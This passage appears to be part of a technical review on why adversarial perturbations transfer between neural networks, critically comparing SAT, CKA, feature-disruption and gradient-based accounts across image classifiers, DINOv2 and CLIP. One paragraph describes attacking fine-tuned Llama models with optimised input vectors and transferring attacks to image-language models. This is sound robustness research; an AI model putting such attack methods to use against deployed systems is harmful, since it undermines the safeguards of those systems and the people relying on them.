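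The captioning comparison is weaker than it first looks. Of two earlier attacks on image-and-text models, SGA only lowered CIDEr to 88.1 and Co-Attack to 98.1, but both are designed to break the match between an image and its text, so they are not the natural baselines for an attack on the encoder's features.

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) had already attacked the same DINOv2 models with a closer rival, EmbedAttack, which maximises plain distance in the output features over 20 steps of PGD. Silva and colleagues describe EmbedAttack and compare their own attack with the task-specific results from the same paper, but leave EmbedAttack out of their tables. The next table puts the numbers together, all at ε = 8.

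| Attack | Depth error, ViT-S | Depth error, ViT-B | mIoU, ViT-S | mIoU, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.46 | 42 | 45 |
| EmbedAttack | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Features and attention | 1.46 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Task-specific | 2.60 | 2.74 | 1 | 1 |

The attention attack has no clear advantage over the plain distance attack. Both are label-free, and both ruin segmentation completely. They also do serious harm to depth estimation, but cause only about half the error of the task-specific attack, in which the attacker knows the depth head.

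EmbedAttack does need one piece of information about the task, to decide which tokens to attack. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the class token for classification and the patch tokens for segmentation and depth. The results of Pulfer and colleagues suggest that an attacker can always attack the patch tokens instead.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried a defence that fine-tunes the encoder, without labels, on perturbed images so that perturbations change its features less. On CIFAR-10, this raised DINO's accuracy under EmbedAttack from 1% to 73%, but only from 0% to 2% under a task-specific attack. A backbone can therefore resist the feature attack its developer trained against while every task built on it remains vulnerable to an attacker who knows the task's head.

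Silva and colleagues found little transfer to other backbones. Perturbations computed on CLIP's transformer moved the correct caption out of first place for 2.4% of images on ALBEF and 5.5% on TCL, two other image-text matching models, and for 6.4% on a ResNet version of CLIP. SGA, which also alters the text, did only slightly better, at 3.9% to 11.2%. Silva and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget for this test. If it was ε = 2, as in their other retrieval experiments, no pixel changed by more than two levels, and the perturbations were even smaller than those of Pulfer and colleagues.

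*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports stronger transfer for attacks on CLIP. It defines transfer between models and transfer between tasks as separate properties and reports both for a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any image. Attacks computed on a foundation model can therefore transfer well, but the attacker has to design them to do so.

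## What transfer reveals about the similarity of two networks

According to the shared-feature hypothesis, attacks transfer because different networks learn similar features. Testing whether an attack transfers requires only perturbed images and the target model's answers. However, a successful attack is limited evidence that two networks represent images alike, because a wrong answer gives little information about what happened to the features inside the target, and several factors besides similarity affect whether the answer is wrong.

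### Disruption inside the target model

Inkawhich and colleagues measured the change inside the target directly. They reused the small classifiers from their Feature Distribution Attack, which estimate the probability p of one class from one layer's feature map. For a chosen class t, a perturbation δ and the feature map f_l of layer l,

disruption = p(t | f_l(x + δ)) − p(t | f_l(x))

If the classifier at one layer gives a photograph of a goose a 2% probability of being a fire truck before the attack and 82% after it, the disruption at that layer is 0.80. Each network has its own classifiers, trained on its own features, so the measure works even if no channel in the target network corresponds to any channel in the source network.

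Attacks on the output layer caused the most disruption in the source model's last layers, but not necessarily in the target's. Disruption from attacks on an early layer faded with depth. The attacks that transferred best caused high disruption throughout both networks.

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) repeated the measurement with a ResNet-50 as the source and a DenseNet-121 as the target. Targeted MI-FGSM disrupted only the last few layers of the source and had very little effect anywhere in the target. Attacking one intermediate layer disrupted the middle of both networks much more, and attacking several layers extended the disruption to earlier and later layers. The disruption still dropped sharply in the last few layers unless the attack also used the source's classification loss.

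Measurements on the target network are more informative than those on the source. In the source, the attack optimises against the same classifier that later measures the disruption, so a high value at the attacked layer is almost guaranteed. The attack uses none of the target's classifiers. If they also classify the features as a fire truck's, the same pixel changes have moved both networks' features towards those each network produces for that class. This is better evidence of a shared representation than a wrong label, but it is not conclusive. The small classifiers were trained on ordinary images, and a perturbation may change their output to "fire truck" without making the features resemble a fire truck's in other respects.

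The measure also needs a target class, which NRDM and dispersion reduction do not have. The fall in the original class's probability would be a natural substitute, but Inkawhich and colleagues reported disruption only for targeted attacks.

### Similarity by attack transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, defined the similarity of two networks by how well attacks transfer between them. Take the images that networks A and B both classify correctly. Let e(A→B) be the share of these that B misclassifies after an attack computed on A, and e(B→A) the share for the opposite direction. Their score, similarity by attack transferability (SAT), is

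SAT(A, B) = log max{s, 100 · [e(A→B) + e(B→A)] / 2}

where s is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. If every attack succeeds in both directions, the score is log 100, or 4.61. An average success rate of 50% gives 3.91.

Hwang and colleagues computed the SAT score for every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images and 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8. They chose only networks with a clean accuracy between 79% and 83% to keep differences in accuracy from affecting the results. Because PGD is a label-based attack, SAT compares how the networks' answers respond to small pixel changes and does not compare their features directly. The results depended little on the attack. On eight of the networks, scores from PGD correlated at 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. BIA, which trains a generator to disrupt features, gave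 similar results for the few source networks that had a ready-made generator.

A clustering algorithm sorted the 69 networks into ten groups, which only partly followed the usual division into convolutional networks and transformers:

- Plain transformers such as ViT-S and DeiT shared a group with two fully connected networks, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S. All of them start by cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
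- Swin shared a group with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Both start with patches of 4 by 4 pixels.
- Most ResNets and their close relatives formed a group of their own.
- A ViT with larger patches, of 32 by 32 pixels, fell into a group made up mainly of convolutional networks.

The first group fits the earlier finding that perturbations computed on a ViT are unusually effective against fully connected networks.

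Hwang and colleagues investigated which design choices explain the scores by describing each network by 13 components and training a regression model to predict SAT from the differences between two networks. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or fully connected) mattered most. The design of the first layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as the normalisation, the activation function and the use of attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, had little effect. The exact ranking is uncertain because the components tend to occur together. For example, nearly all the transformers use the same normalisation and activation function, so a regression cannot cleanly separate their effects from that of the basic type.

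Training also had a large effect. The table gives the average SAT between networks of the same architecture, with the transfer rate in brackets.

| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average over all pairs of the 69 architectures was 2.73, or a transfer rate of about 15%. Hwang and colleagues concluded that architecture creates more diversity than training does, but their results also support more emphasis on training. Changing only the training method of a ResNet-50 lowers the transfer rate from 69% to 26%, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by a further 11 points. Architecture alone doesn't explain the second drop, because the 69 networks also differ somewhat in how they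 were trained.

If SAT measures something real about the networks, it should predict more than attack success. Hwang and colleagues therefore averaged the outputs of two networks at a time, expecting dissimilar networks to correct each other's mistakes. Over all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and the reduction in errors was −0.32. More similar networks tended to reduce errors less, as expected, but SAT explains only about a tenth of the variation. Combining five networks from five different groups reduced the average error rate by 14.1%, compared with 12.6% for five networks from one group and 14.0% for five chosen at random.

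### Comparing activations with CKA

SAT estimates similarity from transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) measures the two separately and tests whether one predicts the other. Its similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index Kornblith and colleagues introduced to compare layers.

CKA starts with the activations of two layers on the same n images. For the first layer, let K be the n by n table whose entry for images i and j is the dot product of their activations. Let L be the same table for the second layer. The next step is to centre both tables, which has the same effect as subtracting each activation's average over the images, so a component that all the images share does not count. In the notation of *RL's Razor* (2025), which uses CKA to track how language models change during training,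 the result is

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ · ‖L̄‖)

where the bars mark the centred tables and ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same way, up to a change of scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

CKA compares relations between images, so the two layers can have different channels, and even different numbers of channels. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves the score unchanged, although other linear changes can alter it. Suppose one network gives a patch of dog the activations (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5) and another gives the same values in the order (1.5, 5, 1, 0.5). If the second network reorders the channels the same way for every image, CKA is exactly 1, but the cosine similarity of the two lists is only 0.48 because it compares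 them channel by channel.

Klause and Bunzel applied CKA to 20 convolutional networks, from AlexNet to large DenseNets and RegNets. The first layers were the most alike, in line with the shared-feature hypothesis. The scores for whole networks ranged only from 0.32 (VGG-11 and DenseNet-201) to 0.57 (SqueezeNet and MNASNet) and averaged 0.45. These scores include comparisons between layers at very different depths, which lowers the score for every pair. A second score, limited to layers at similar relative depths, ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75.

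They then transferred 14 attacks between the networks and calculated four kinds of correlation between similarity and success. Some correlations appeared when the source was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet, but none appeared for ResNets or RegNets, and no attack showed a consistent relation across all the networks. The second similarity score predicted success no better. Even some of the strong correlations meant little, because the success rates varied so little. For example, the success rates of attacks computed on AlexNet differed by only seven percentage points between targets.

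The exceptions came from a decision tree that predicted the success rate for each pair of networks. Its predictions were within one percentage point in 96% of test cases for targeted attacks that use only a network's outputs, and in 91% for the targeted versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network. For all attacks together, the tree did worse than guessing the average.

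The tree may have made those accurate predictions without relying on similarity. It also received the number of layers in each network, which often identifies the network. The success rates of these attacks depended very little on the source, so the tree could learn each target's usual rate from the training cases and repeat it for the test cases.

The success rates are also puzzling. Carlini–Wagner perturbations reportedly fooled other networks on about 93% of images, while attacks on the source model itself averaged 87%. Untargeted PGD, which usually transfers much better than Carlini–Wagner, reached only 46%, and targeted PGD, which is normally worse at causing errors, reached 75%. The networks listed as hardest to fool, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, are also among the least accurate on clean images. These results would make sense if the figures were the share of images that the target still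 classified correctly. That mix-up would reverse the paper's conclusions about which networks make good sources and easy targets. It would not affect the lack of a consistent correlation, because Klause and Bunzel ignored the sign of each correlation.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless base a testing procedure on this study. They recommend that developers test a new model with attacks from at least one source with a CKA of about 0.55 or more and at least one with 0.35 or less. They say the earlier work demonstrated that CKA can estimate attack success, which overstates its results, and they add no experiments. Testing with varied sources is still sensible, but there is little evidence that these thresholds select the right ones.

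### The same function in different coordinates

CKA ignores the order and rotation of channels because nothing makes them match across separately trained networks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) showed how this mismatch affects attacks by comparing ordinary attacks, which change the input, with attacks that add a perturbation directly to a layer's activations.

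Their argument starts with a network that turns an image x into activations φ(x) and multiplies these by weights w to get its output, w · φ(x). A second network stores the same information in other coordinates. Its activations are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every image, including every perturbed one, so an attack on the input harms both equally. Adding the same perturbation d to each network's activations changes the first network's output by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd), which is generally a different amount.

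Two networks can have the same channels in a different order. In this example, the dog's-ear channel comes first in one network and second in the other, and its value is 5 in both. Each network outputs the value of its ear channel, so both output 5. Subtracting 3 from the first channel of both networks lowers the first network's output to 2 but leaves the second's at 5, because the second network's output does not depend on its first channel. If the attacker instead changes the pixels so that the ear response falls to 2, both networks output 2, regardless of which channel represents the ear.

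Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much harm to expect if Q is a random rotation of H coordinates and the attacker uses the best perturbation for the first network. The harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction averages zero, so the perturbation helps the second network as often as it hurts it. Its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), or about 5% for 256 coordinates, the number of channels in VGG-16's third block.

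To test the idea, they trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make one network, the source, assign all of them to another class. Input perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the source, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on the source but had little or no effect on the others. A larger budget made them stronger only on the source, and computing them on up to seven networks at once did not help. Some layer 1 perturbations did transfer, possibly because the networks' coordinates have diverged less there.

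The contrast may be sharper than under normal attack conditions. The budgets ran from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they often do in software, the smallest budget was about 64 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale, four times the typical 16. The largest would let the attacker replace the whole image, for example with a picture of the other class, which would fool every network. The failure of the activation attacks does not depend on the budgets being this large.

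Attacks transferred again when the networks' coordinates matched. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model, Llama 3 3B, on three datasets and saved several versions of each resulting model. They attacked these models by placing 80 optimised vectors before the text, which bypasses the ordinary text input. The attack often worked as well on related versions as on the source, but it almost always failed between separately developed models. Attacks also transferred between models that combine an image encoder with a language model when they optimised the perturbation at the point where image features enter the language model.

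The fine-tuned versions had an average cosine similarity of activations above 0.9 and CKA above 0.99. Separately developed models had cosine similarity below 0.05, but their CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. A high CKA therefore did not guarantee that these perturbations would transfer, which is expected because CKA ignores coordinates. But some of the high scores may be inflated, because the formula in the paper omits the centring step and would count a component common to all inputs as similarity.

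None of this refutes feature disruption attacks, because NRDM and its successors use the source model's activations only to choose a perturbation of the pixels, and the target then computes its own features from the changed image. NRDM's objective does not depend on the rotation of the features, since rotating two feature maps together leaves the distance between them unchanged. Rotation can change dispersion reduction's objective. For example, four activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) have a standard deviation of zero, but the same point in rotated coordinates can be (2, 0, 0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1. Reordering the channels affects neither objective.

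The ten ResNet-18s had the same design, training images and task, and input perturbations transferred well between them, but they did not store their features in matching coordinates. Any "shared features" in such networks must therefore be similar responses to changes in the image, which each network may represent differently.

The proof also assumes that both networks agree on every image, including perturbed ones. Two real classifiers with 95% accuracy mostly agree on ordinary photographs, but they may respond differently to an adversarial pattern, so an attack on the input may or may not transfer between them.

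### Budget, robustness and gradients

Even a similar response to the image is only part of what determines transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a study from 2018, relates transfer to three other quantities: the size of the target's input gradients, how well the source's and target's gradients align, and how much the source's loss varies. A simple approximation shows the role of the first two. Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the source's and target's losses with respect to the pixels. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

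ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos(g_S, g_T)

The cosine is the only one of these three factors that compares the networks. The first is the attacker's budget, and the second is the target's general sensitivity to small pixel changes. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found evidence that this sensitivity affects transfer in a test with VGG-16 as the target. Perturbed images with larger input gradients on the target tended to transfer better, whichever network or attack had produced them.

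A robust target can appear dissimilar because it is hard to fool. NRDM barely harmed an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but that alone does not show the network had learned different features. SAT has the same problem. If a direct attack fools a robust network on only 40% of images, the network's similarity to itself is log 40, or 3.69, which is lower than the 4.23 scored by two ordinary ResNet-50s with different starting weights. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can break the score's assumptions, and left such networks out of their main analysis. In a separate test, five adversarially trained ResNet-18s had an average SAT of 3.15, which could reflect differences between them, their resistance to attack, or both.

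The budget can even reverse a comparison. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared models of a fruit fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks, all of which detect the direction of motion in a video. When each perturbation was just large enough to fool its source, 15% transferred between fly models and 29% between convolutional networks of the same size. At a fixed budget, 61% transferred between fly models and 50% between the convolutional networks. Which family looked more uniform therefore depended on how the budget was set. The comparison included only six convolutional networks, two of each size, so the rates for that family are uncertain.

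Transfer also depends on the attack method. Pulfer and colleagues found that SIA did far more harm than plain PGD between the same two backbones, with perturbations of the same size. This is less of a problem for ranking pairs of networks, because Hwang and colleagues found that different attacks give closely correlated scores. But it means that a single transfer rate doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of similarity.

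Some source networks also transfer well for reasons largely unrelated to their resemblance to the target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared ResNet-18 sources for attacks on VGG-16 networks trained in various ways on CIFAR-10. The best sources were always those trained to have a smooth loss, which changes gradually as the input or the weights change. They beat even sources trained by the same method as the target. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that stopping the source's training early improved transfer, and attributed this to gradients that are more like those of other networks. Its measurements linked similar gradients with better transfer, but indicated that other factors also play a part.

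### Transfer in one direction

In ordinary use, similarity means that network A resembles network B as much as B resembles A. CKA and SAT are symmetric in this way, but transfer is not. Suppose the gradients of two networks have a cosine of 0.2, and that A's gradient has length 10 while B's has length 1. By the approximation above, a perturbation of length 1 computed on A raises B's loss by 0.2, but one computed on B raises A's loss by 2. The difference comes entirely from A's greater sensitivity.

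An irregular loss in the source model also makes transfer asymmetric. In an example from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the search on a complex model got stuck at a point specific to that model, while the point found on a simpler model fooled both.

Large asymmetries also occur between image classifiers. In the tests of Inkawhich and colleagues, attacks computed on VGG-19 had a targeted success rate of only 2.3%. They never disrupted any target layer by more than about 40%, while attacks computed on the other two source networks reached about 80%. Yet when VGG-19 was the target, attacks computed on DenseNet-121 made it output the chosen class on 29% of images. The first success rate comes from a test with ten classes and the second from one with 1,000, but that difference is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

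The networks' training data can have a similar effect. The five-layer attack of Inkawhich and colleagues reached about 59% error and 45.5% targeted success when transferred from a 1,000-class ResNet-50 to a 15-category DenseNet-121. With the training sets swapped, the error was again about 59%, but targeted success was only 12%. Part of this drop is unsurprising, since it is harder to produce one particular answer out of 1,000 than one out of 15. Inkawhich and colleagues also suggest that a network trained on a few broad categories learns less detailed features, which would be less useful to the attacker.

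SAT hides such differences because it averages the two directions. The label-based attacks crafted on Inception-v3 fooled a ViT on 38% of images, and those crafted on the ViT fooled Inception-v3 on 75%. These rates would give a score of about 4.0, the same as for two networks whose attacks each fool the other on 57% of images. Reporting both rates would preserve the asymmetry but not explain it. Researchers would also need each network's error rate under direct attack at the same budget to tell whether a target is generally fragile or shares a particular weakness with the source.
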